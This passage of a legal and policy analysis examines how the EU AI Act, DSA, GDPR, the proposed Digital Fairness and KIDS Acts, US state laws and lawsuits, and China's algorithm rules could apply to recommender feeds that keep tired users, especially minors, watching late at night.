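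Their test would suit a tired adult well, because they treat vulnerability as dependent on the situation. They point out that the DSA's recitals refer to people "in vulnerable positions", which anyone can be in at times. But a regulator would still have to decide how much captured attention is too much. Some of the studies they cite also show only correlations. One links social media use before bed to disturbed sleep, but insomnia could explain that link.

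### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out its conditions, using guidelines that the Commission published in 2025. All of these must be met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
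2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

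The hypothetical feed from the first section has learned to show tired people clips with unresolved endings late at night. It easily meets the first condition, because the Act defines AI systems to include software that infers recommendations from its inputs.

The second condition is harder to meet, but the feed could meet it by using a purposefully manipulative technique. The guidelines define these techniques as those that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors that make people easier to influence. Being tired at 1 a.m. fits the last of these well. The feed's technique isn't subliminal in the usual sense, because the user sees every clip, whereas the guidelines give examples such as images that flash by too quickly for people to notice. The feed also doesn't tell the user anything false.

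According to the guidelines, the ban can apply to a system that manipulates people even if its provider intended no harm, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have intended the manipulation. This largely meets what Franklin and colleagues asked for when the law was a draft. The guidelines make an exception if the effect is incidental and the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. A platform would probably argue that it had only predicted watch time and that it offers break reminders. That argument would be weaker if the Commission had already found the reminders ineffective under the DSA.

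The ban also applies when people notice a manipulative technique but can't resist it, as with the user in the first section who understands what the feed is doing and wants to stop but keeps scrolling.

For the third condition, an authority would need to know what people would have done without the technique. A platform could find out by switching off the night-time adjustment for a random group of users. If users who still had the adjustment stayed two minutes longer on average, the influence would probably be too minor to count as material, though a few of them could have stayed much longer. If they stayed an hour longer, it would be hard to call the influence ordinary persuasion.

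The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm. To decide whether harm is significant, an authority considers its severity, cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Losing half an hour of sleep once is trivial, but losing it on 200 nights a year adds up to 100 hours and might qualify as significant. But the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case. A feed that keeps 50 million people up three minutes longer deprives them of 2.5 million hours of sleep a night, perhaps without significantly harming any one of them. The DSA, which deals with risks across a whole platform, is better suited to such harm.

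### Whether tiredness is a protected vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The ban requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not intent. It protects only people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines treat that list as complete, so fatigue alone doesn't count. Nyhan and colleagues criticise this gap in laws that list vulnerable groups.

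If a feed keeps 14-year-olds awake because people of that age find it harder to stop, it exploits a vulnerability due to age. The guidelines give the example of an AI-powered toy that holds children's interest by encouraging them to complete increasingly risky challenges. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that risks acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for children. A serious enough sleep or mood disorder might also count as a disability.

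The guidelines apply Article 5(1)(a) to the exploitation of people outside the listed groups. The table shows how the two bans could plausibly apply to three invented feeds. No court has ruled on cases like these.

| Effect of the feed | Manipulative technique, under (a)? | Listed vulnerability, under (b)? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps adults up three minutes longer | Arguable | No | Unlikely |
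| Keeps tired adults up an hour longer on most nights | Probably | No | Plausible |
| Keeps 14-year-olds up an hour longer on most nights | Probably | Yes, if it works because of their age | More likely |

### Why most feeds probably escape the ban

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold for the two bans is deliberately high, so that they cover only very specific uses of AI. An ordinary feed could fall short of it in several ways. Showing football videos to people who like football doesn't exploit a weakness. If a feed does exploit one, the effect on each person may be too small. If the effect is large, an authority still has to connect a harm such as lost sleep to the ranking, although messages from friends or insomnia may also have kept the person awake.

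Companies can also reduce their legal risk without changing the ranking much. According to the guidelines, transparency, user controls and compliance with other laws help to show that a system stays within lawful persuasion. In one of the guidelines' examples, a music service may detect people's moods and recommend songs to match, as long as it avoids exposing them to too much depressive content. By analogy, a feed that detects tiredness wouldn't break the law merely by responding to it, for instance by suggesting quieter videos or advising the person to go to bed.

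To apply the ban to a feed that exploits fatigue, an authority would therefore need the tests of tired and rested users described earlier. Those tests are missing from the public evidence, but the Commission can already ask a company under the DSA why it hasn't produced that evidence about its own users.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may also apply to harmful feeds, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it has no comparably high threshold. It requires companies to process personal data fairly, which rules out uses that are unjustifiably harmful, unexpected or misleading. The Irish data protection authority has found that TikTok broke this rule by nudging children towards settings that made their accounts public, and TikTok's challenge is pending at the EU's Court of Justice. A feed that used someone's viewing history to keep them awake might also be unfair, but the TikTok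 case concerned the design of its settings, and extending that finding to ranking would be new.

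## New laws and court cases on addictive feeds

Some lawmakers now regulate feeds directly instead of relying on general duties to assess risk. The European Commission proposed two such laws in the autumn of 2026, New York and California passed theirs in 2024, and China has banned recommendation models that induce addiction since 2022. Americans who sue for damages cannot rely on such a statute, so they argue that the apps are defectively designed.

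These approaches require proof of different things, and an invented case shows how much that matters. A company tests a new ranking on a random half of its users and leaves the interface unchanged. People with the new ranking use the app 8 per cent more between midnight and 5 a.m. Nobody intended this, but the analysts see the result, and the company launches the ranking for everyone.

### The Digital Fairness Act

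The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed two months earlier, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

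Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, some interactions with AI, and engagement streaks, which reward people for returning daily. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), a feature is covered if the company designed it to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. An authority could therefore use the company's test results as evidence, even if no document contains an instruction to encourage compulsive use. The company would then have to let users switch the feature off.

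The traditional test in consumer law is whether a trader distorted a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, so a company could wrong a user who spends time but no money. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), a breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so an authority enforcing the off switch wouldn't have to show that anyone's decision was distorted.

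The rules would apply to any trader that targets EU consumers, not only to the very large platforms that have to assess systemic risks under the DSA. The Commission could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the law would start to apply 12 months after it enters into force.

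### The KIDS Act

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, is stricter but protects only minors. Article 9 forbids companies to design or operate social media and video-sharing platforms in a way that aims to make minors use them compulsively or excessively, or that would probably have this effect. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, lists the designs that the article identifies:

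- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose benefits

The article covers how a platform operates as well as its design, so it could apply to a ranking model that comes to encourage excessive use long after the interface was designed. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the proposal would also ban push notifications during sleeping hours and feeds based on profiling.

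These protections would apply by default to anyone the platform hasn't established is over 18. Children under 13 generally couldn't have an account. Children aged 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" run through a parent's account, with screen time capped at an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). From 15, teenagers could open their own accounts and would keep the design protections until they turned 18.

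Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says the proposal reverses the burden of proof, so platforms have to show they are safe by design. LaCasse reports that platforms would submit compliance plans to the Commission and have an independent auditor examine new products. Investigations would finish within 90 days, and fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. LaCasse says these duties would apply to very large platforms, while Galissaire describes a wider scope, with national authorities supervising smaller services. This proposal also needs approval from Parliament and the member states.

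### Too little protection or too much regulation

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, objects that the off switch leaves adults to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them using the app. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing tedious and people blamed the law. The Commission considered switching the features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Consumer groups had asked for that default and a change to the burden of proof in BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025). BEUC's director still called the final proposal "much-needed", according to Kitson's *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (2026).

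The evidence supports her concern about defaults. Everyone in the Netflix trial had autoplay on, although most disliked it, and about half of those who had to turn it off planned to turn it back on. Suppose 100 million users of a platform behave the same way, and only 5 per cent would find and use an off switch. Adding the switch would then stop autoplay for 5 million people, while turning autoplay off by default would stop it for about 50 million and still let the others turn it back on.

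Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This figure is weak evidence of public opinion, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people choose whether to answer a consultation.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, criticizes the proposal. It argues that nobody can diagnose social media addiction, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause it, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe how people read a good book. The first point is correct, but it doesn't weaken the case for an off switch, because a feature can keep people on a platform longer than they want without making them ill. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, since a company can't tell from those two words how much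 use is too much.

Another industry objection concerns how firms would identify vulnerable people. The Digital Fairness Act would recognise vulnerability that comes from circumstances grave enough to impair someone's judgment. Peters (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* that CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argues that firms might have to monitor users and process sensitive data to recognise such people. Requiring platforms to detect tiredness in order to protect tired users would be perverse, but a company can foresee that many of its users are tired at 1 a.m. without knowing which ones. Under the articles on personalised advertising and pricing, traders also don't have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. Ordinary tiredness may not be grave enough to count as vulnerability anyway.

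CCIA also complains of overlap, and here it has a point, because one teenager's autoplay setting could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act and consumer law, which different authorities enforce. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok had already told the Commission's consultation that existing law deals with these harms. Their argument would be more convincing if they accepted the Commission's reading of that law, but TikTok is contesting the Commission's DSA findings about its feed.

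The Commission expects the Digital Fairness Act and the enforcement reforms proposed with it to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). That is about €30 per person. The estimate includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how much viewing counts as lost.

### State laws in the United States

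New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 broadly define an addictive feed as one that selects or orders other users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Search results, private messages and posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow are generally exempt. A state therefore has to prove only that a feed is personalised, not that it makes anyone watch too much. The definition also covers personalised feeds that children use only briefly or to learn something.

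Both laws let platforms show such feeds to minors only with a parent's consent. Without it, platforms can still show minors the newest posts from accounts they follow. Both laws also restrict notifications to minors from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent consents, and California's law extends this to school hours during the school year. The state attorneys general enforce the laws, and New York can seek up to $5,000 per violation.

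New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules. Her office proposed draft rules in September 2025. California's statute at first covers only users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, it requires platforms to work out which users are adults.

The main legal threat to these laws is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Companies argue that choosing and ordering posts is expression, as it is for a newspaper editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards. It expressly did not decide whether the argument also covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. Ranking by predicted watch time is close to that description, but most large feeds combine such predictions with content rules, so both sides can cite the ruling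 in their favor.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include the largest platforms, also challenged SB 976. On 31 December 2024 a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications but not its restrictions on feeds. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to block the restrictions on feeds but blocked a rule about displaying the number of likes. It held that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on the facts about each platform, so an association couldn't argue the point for all its members. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own suits two months later. Those suits could force the companies to explain in court what their ranking is meant to express, which would be difficult if it simply shows each user whatever keeps them watching.

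### Design defects in American courts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what other people post. If a teenager develops an eating disorder after watching dieting videos, her parents generally can't sue the platform for hosting them.

Under the product-defect theory, the app's design is at fault instead. A user who claims negligent design must show that the company owed its users reasonable care, that the design fell short of it, and that this was a substantial cause of an injury. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim by the parents of boys killed in a high-speed crash, who argued that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 didn't apply because Snap could have met its duty by changing the filter, without altering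 or removing anything users had posted.

Ranking is a harder case because selecting what people see next resembles publishing. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Google and Snap, ruled on each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and the lack of tools for users to limit their time. She held that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds, algorithms that promote addictive use, and the failure to block late-night use. But she let the plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned people about known risks.

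Plaintiffs can also argue that the ranking is the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, took this view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge". The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar argument about Facebook's algorithm the following year. The companies' own arguments are in tension, because they call the ranking their own expression when they invoke the First Amendment but say it merely delivers other people's content when they invoke Section 230. Calling the ranking the company's speech also carries a risk for plaintiffs, because the First Amendment may then protect it.

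State courts in California have been more receptive to claims about design. In the first of their test cases to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. argued that compulsive use of social media since childhood had damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

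The verdict shows that a jury can accept the theory, but it is weak evidence about recommender systems because the jurors considered the apps' designs as a whole and didn't have to say how much of the harm came from ranking. One person's history also can't show what would have happened to her on a different feed.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about misleading statements on safety and the sexual exploitation of children, so the verdict provides even less evidence about whether feeds are addictive.

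Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta or Google, but thousands of people have brought similar claims. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won that amount, the total would be $18 billion. That risk gives the companies a reason to settle. Unlike a jury's award, a settlement can include changes to the product, such as the time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers that Meta agreed to in August 2026.

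### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022, come closest to explicitly banning fatigue exploitation. Article 8 forbids companies from setting up models that induce addiction or excessive spending, and requires them to review their models, data and results regularly. Article 17 requires companies to offer users either an option that doesn't rely on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Another article protects minors from services that lead them into internet addiction.

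The rules don't give a numerical test for "addicted", so the regulator has wide discretion. The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but the authorities can also order corrections and suspend a service from posting new information. Major platforms must register their algorithms, and the first public list appeared in August 2022.

The best public evidence of enforcement is a campaign from November 2024 to February 2025, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the main internet regulator) and other agencies told platforms to inspect their own algorithms for problems that included inducing addiction and trapping people in narrow "information cocoons". In 2025 Douyin published explanations of how its recommendations work. This shows that the regulator can make companies respond, but it doesn't show that feeds became less compulsive.

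The sleep-reminder experiment, which began about eight weeks after the rules took effect, shows the risk of judging compliance by visible effort. The reminders increased late-night use, but an inspector who counted them would have credited the platform with reducing it.

Chinese companies also use cruder limits. Since September 2021, Douyin has limited users it identifies as under 14 to 40 minutes a day and locked them out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Parents can quickly check whether such a lock works, but a child can get around it by using an adult's account.

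### The midnight case

The table applies each approach to the company whose new ranking raised use after midnight by 8 per cent.

| Approach | What has to be shown | Who has to show it | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act | The company failed to offer an off switch for a feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use | An authority | An off switch |
| KIDS Act | The service isn't designed or run in a way likely to encourage excessive use by minors | The platform, on the Commission's account | No profiling in minors' feeds |
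| New York and California | The platform showed a minor a personalised feed without a parent's consent | The state | An unpersonalised feed for minors |
| American damages suits | Negligent design was a substantial cause of one person's injury | The injured user | Damages, and perhaps a redesign by settlement or court order |
| China's rules | The model induces addiction | The regulator, though companies must review their own models | Whatever the regulator orders |

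Under the Digital Fairness Act, the outcome depends on whether a ranking model counts as a "feature". The Article 17 examples that Domínguez de Olazábal names are parts of an interface or ways of interacting with the user. The Commission had earlier considered letting users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If the final law covers only interfaces, users could switch off autoplay but not the new ranking. An authority could still use the general ban on unfair practices by arguing that the ranking distorted people's decisions to keep watching, but it would need evidence about those decisions, such as how many users regretted staying up.

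A company that has to show its service is safe for minors under the KIDS Act would have to explain why the test's 8 per cent rise in use after midnight isn't a sign of excessive use. If the rise occurred only among adults, it would matter little under this law.

In New York and California, the rise in use after midnight wouldn't affect whether the platform broke the restrictions on feeds. It would break them if it showed minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent, even if the new ranking reduced late-night use. With that consent, it could launch the ranking. Limits on night-time notifications wouldn't prevent the rise, because the extra use in this example comes from people who already have the app open.

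Of the legal approaches, a lawsuit fits this case worst. Suppose a 15-year-old with the new ranking spends an hour on the app after midnight. If the ranking increased her time by the average 8%, she would have spent about 56 minutes without it. A jury would have trouble calling the extra four minutes a substantial cause of her depression. Her lawyers could make a stronger case by challenging the app's design as a whole, or by finding evidence that the new ranking affected people like her much more than average. They could also argue that the company knew about the rise in use and failed to warn anyone.

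Chinese regulators decide what counts as inducing addiction, so they could either ignore the 8 per cent or act on it without any of this evidence. Users have no reliable way to make them act, and a company has little chance of contesting their decision in court.

### What bans on features leave out

Bans on features such as autoplay are easy to enforce, because an inspector can open the app and see whether the next video starts by itself. But a company that removes a banned feature still earns money from every extra minute people spend in the app. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive design predictably results from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, the company will look for other ways to keep people watching.

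Suppose a user continues after each clip with probability 0.90, so that the average session lasts 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 clips. A ban on autoplay lowers the probability to 0.85, and sessions fall to 6.7 clips. The company then retunes its ranking to favour clips that people find hard to stop at, which raises the probability to 0.88. Sessions recover to 8.3 clips, regaining half of what the ban removed, while the app still complies with the ban. The company may not intend this, because a model that trains on new data every day will learn which clips keep people watching when they have to press a button to continue.

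The Digital Fairness Act contains a clause against conduct that undermines compliance with its digital rules. An authority might apply it to deliberate retuning, but would find it hard to use against a model that had simply continued to learn. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs*, a paper on EU law, recommends extending the legal concept of dark patterns beyond interfaces to algorithmic systems. The law could then cover such a model, but an authority would still have to show what the algorithm does.

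New York and California regulate ranking directly by restricting its use of personal data. This would stop a feed from learning that a particular girl finds cliffhangers hard to resist at 1 a.m. However, a platform could still show every child the clips that held the average viewer longest the night before, because that ranking uses no information about the individual child. The earlier studies of less personalised feeds suggest that many people would use such a feed less and enjoy it somewhat less, but none of the studies measured sleep.

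Feature bans can still be useful when a company recovers some of the loss. In the example above, users watch 1.7 fewer clips per session even after the company adjusts. If a feature does harm regardless of the ranking, removing it helps, and regulators can ban it without waiting for years of research into recommenders.

### Whether outcomes can be measured

A law could instead regulate results, for example by forbidding a company to launch a ranking that raises minors' use after midnight by more than 2 per cent. The limit would apply whether the rise came from autoplay, notifications or the model. The company could choose the cheapest remedy, and an auditor could verify the figure from the company's logs without understanding the algorithm.

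The burden of proof would decide whether such a rule worked. If an authority had to prove a rise, the company could run a test too small to detect one. If the company had to prove that any rise was below the limit, a small test would count against it. The number of minors it would need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² × σ²/m²

where m is the permitted rise and σ the standard deviation of night-time use. The number 1.64 gives a ranking that raises use by exactly the permitted amount only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The 0.84 gives one with no effect an 80 per cent chance. Most minors don't use an app after midnight on a given night and a few use it for hours, so suppose that σ is three times the average. With a limit of 2 per cent, the test needs about 280,000 minors per group.

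| Permitted rise | Minors needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 280,000 |
| 5% | about 44,000 |
| 10% | about 11,000 |

The largest platforms could easily run the strictest test, but a service with 50,000 teenage users couldn't. A law could let small services meet a looser limit or avoid using features on a banned list.

A limit on each launch also wouldn't prevent gradual growth. Ten changes that each raise night-time use by 1.5 per cent would all pass, but together raise it by 16 per cent. The law would therefore also need to limit how far night-time use on the current feed can exceed that of a random group of users whose feed has stayed the same for a year or more, as in the long-term comparison described earlier.

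The choice of which outcome to measure is more contentious than the statistics. Total use after midnight is easy to record, but it includes teenagers chatting with friends during the holidays. A company could also reduce it by making the night-time feed worse for everyone, or by shifting the extra viewing to the hour before midnight. A limit on night-time use would be hard to justify for adults, many of whom work at night or like staying up. The measure suggested earlier, time beyond the limits people set for themselves, would suit them better.

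Lawmakers already restrict minors' night-time use whether or not the child agrees, so recorded use after midnight is a more defensible measure for this group. But the platform would have to identify minors accurately. If a quarter of the users it classed as minors were adults with similar night-time use whom the new ranking didn't affect, a 2.6 per cent rise among actual minors would be measured as slightly less than 2 per cent, and the ranking would appear to meet the limit.
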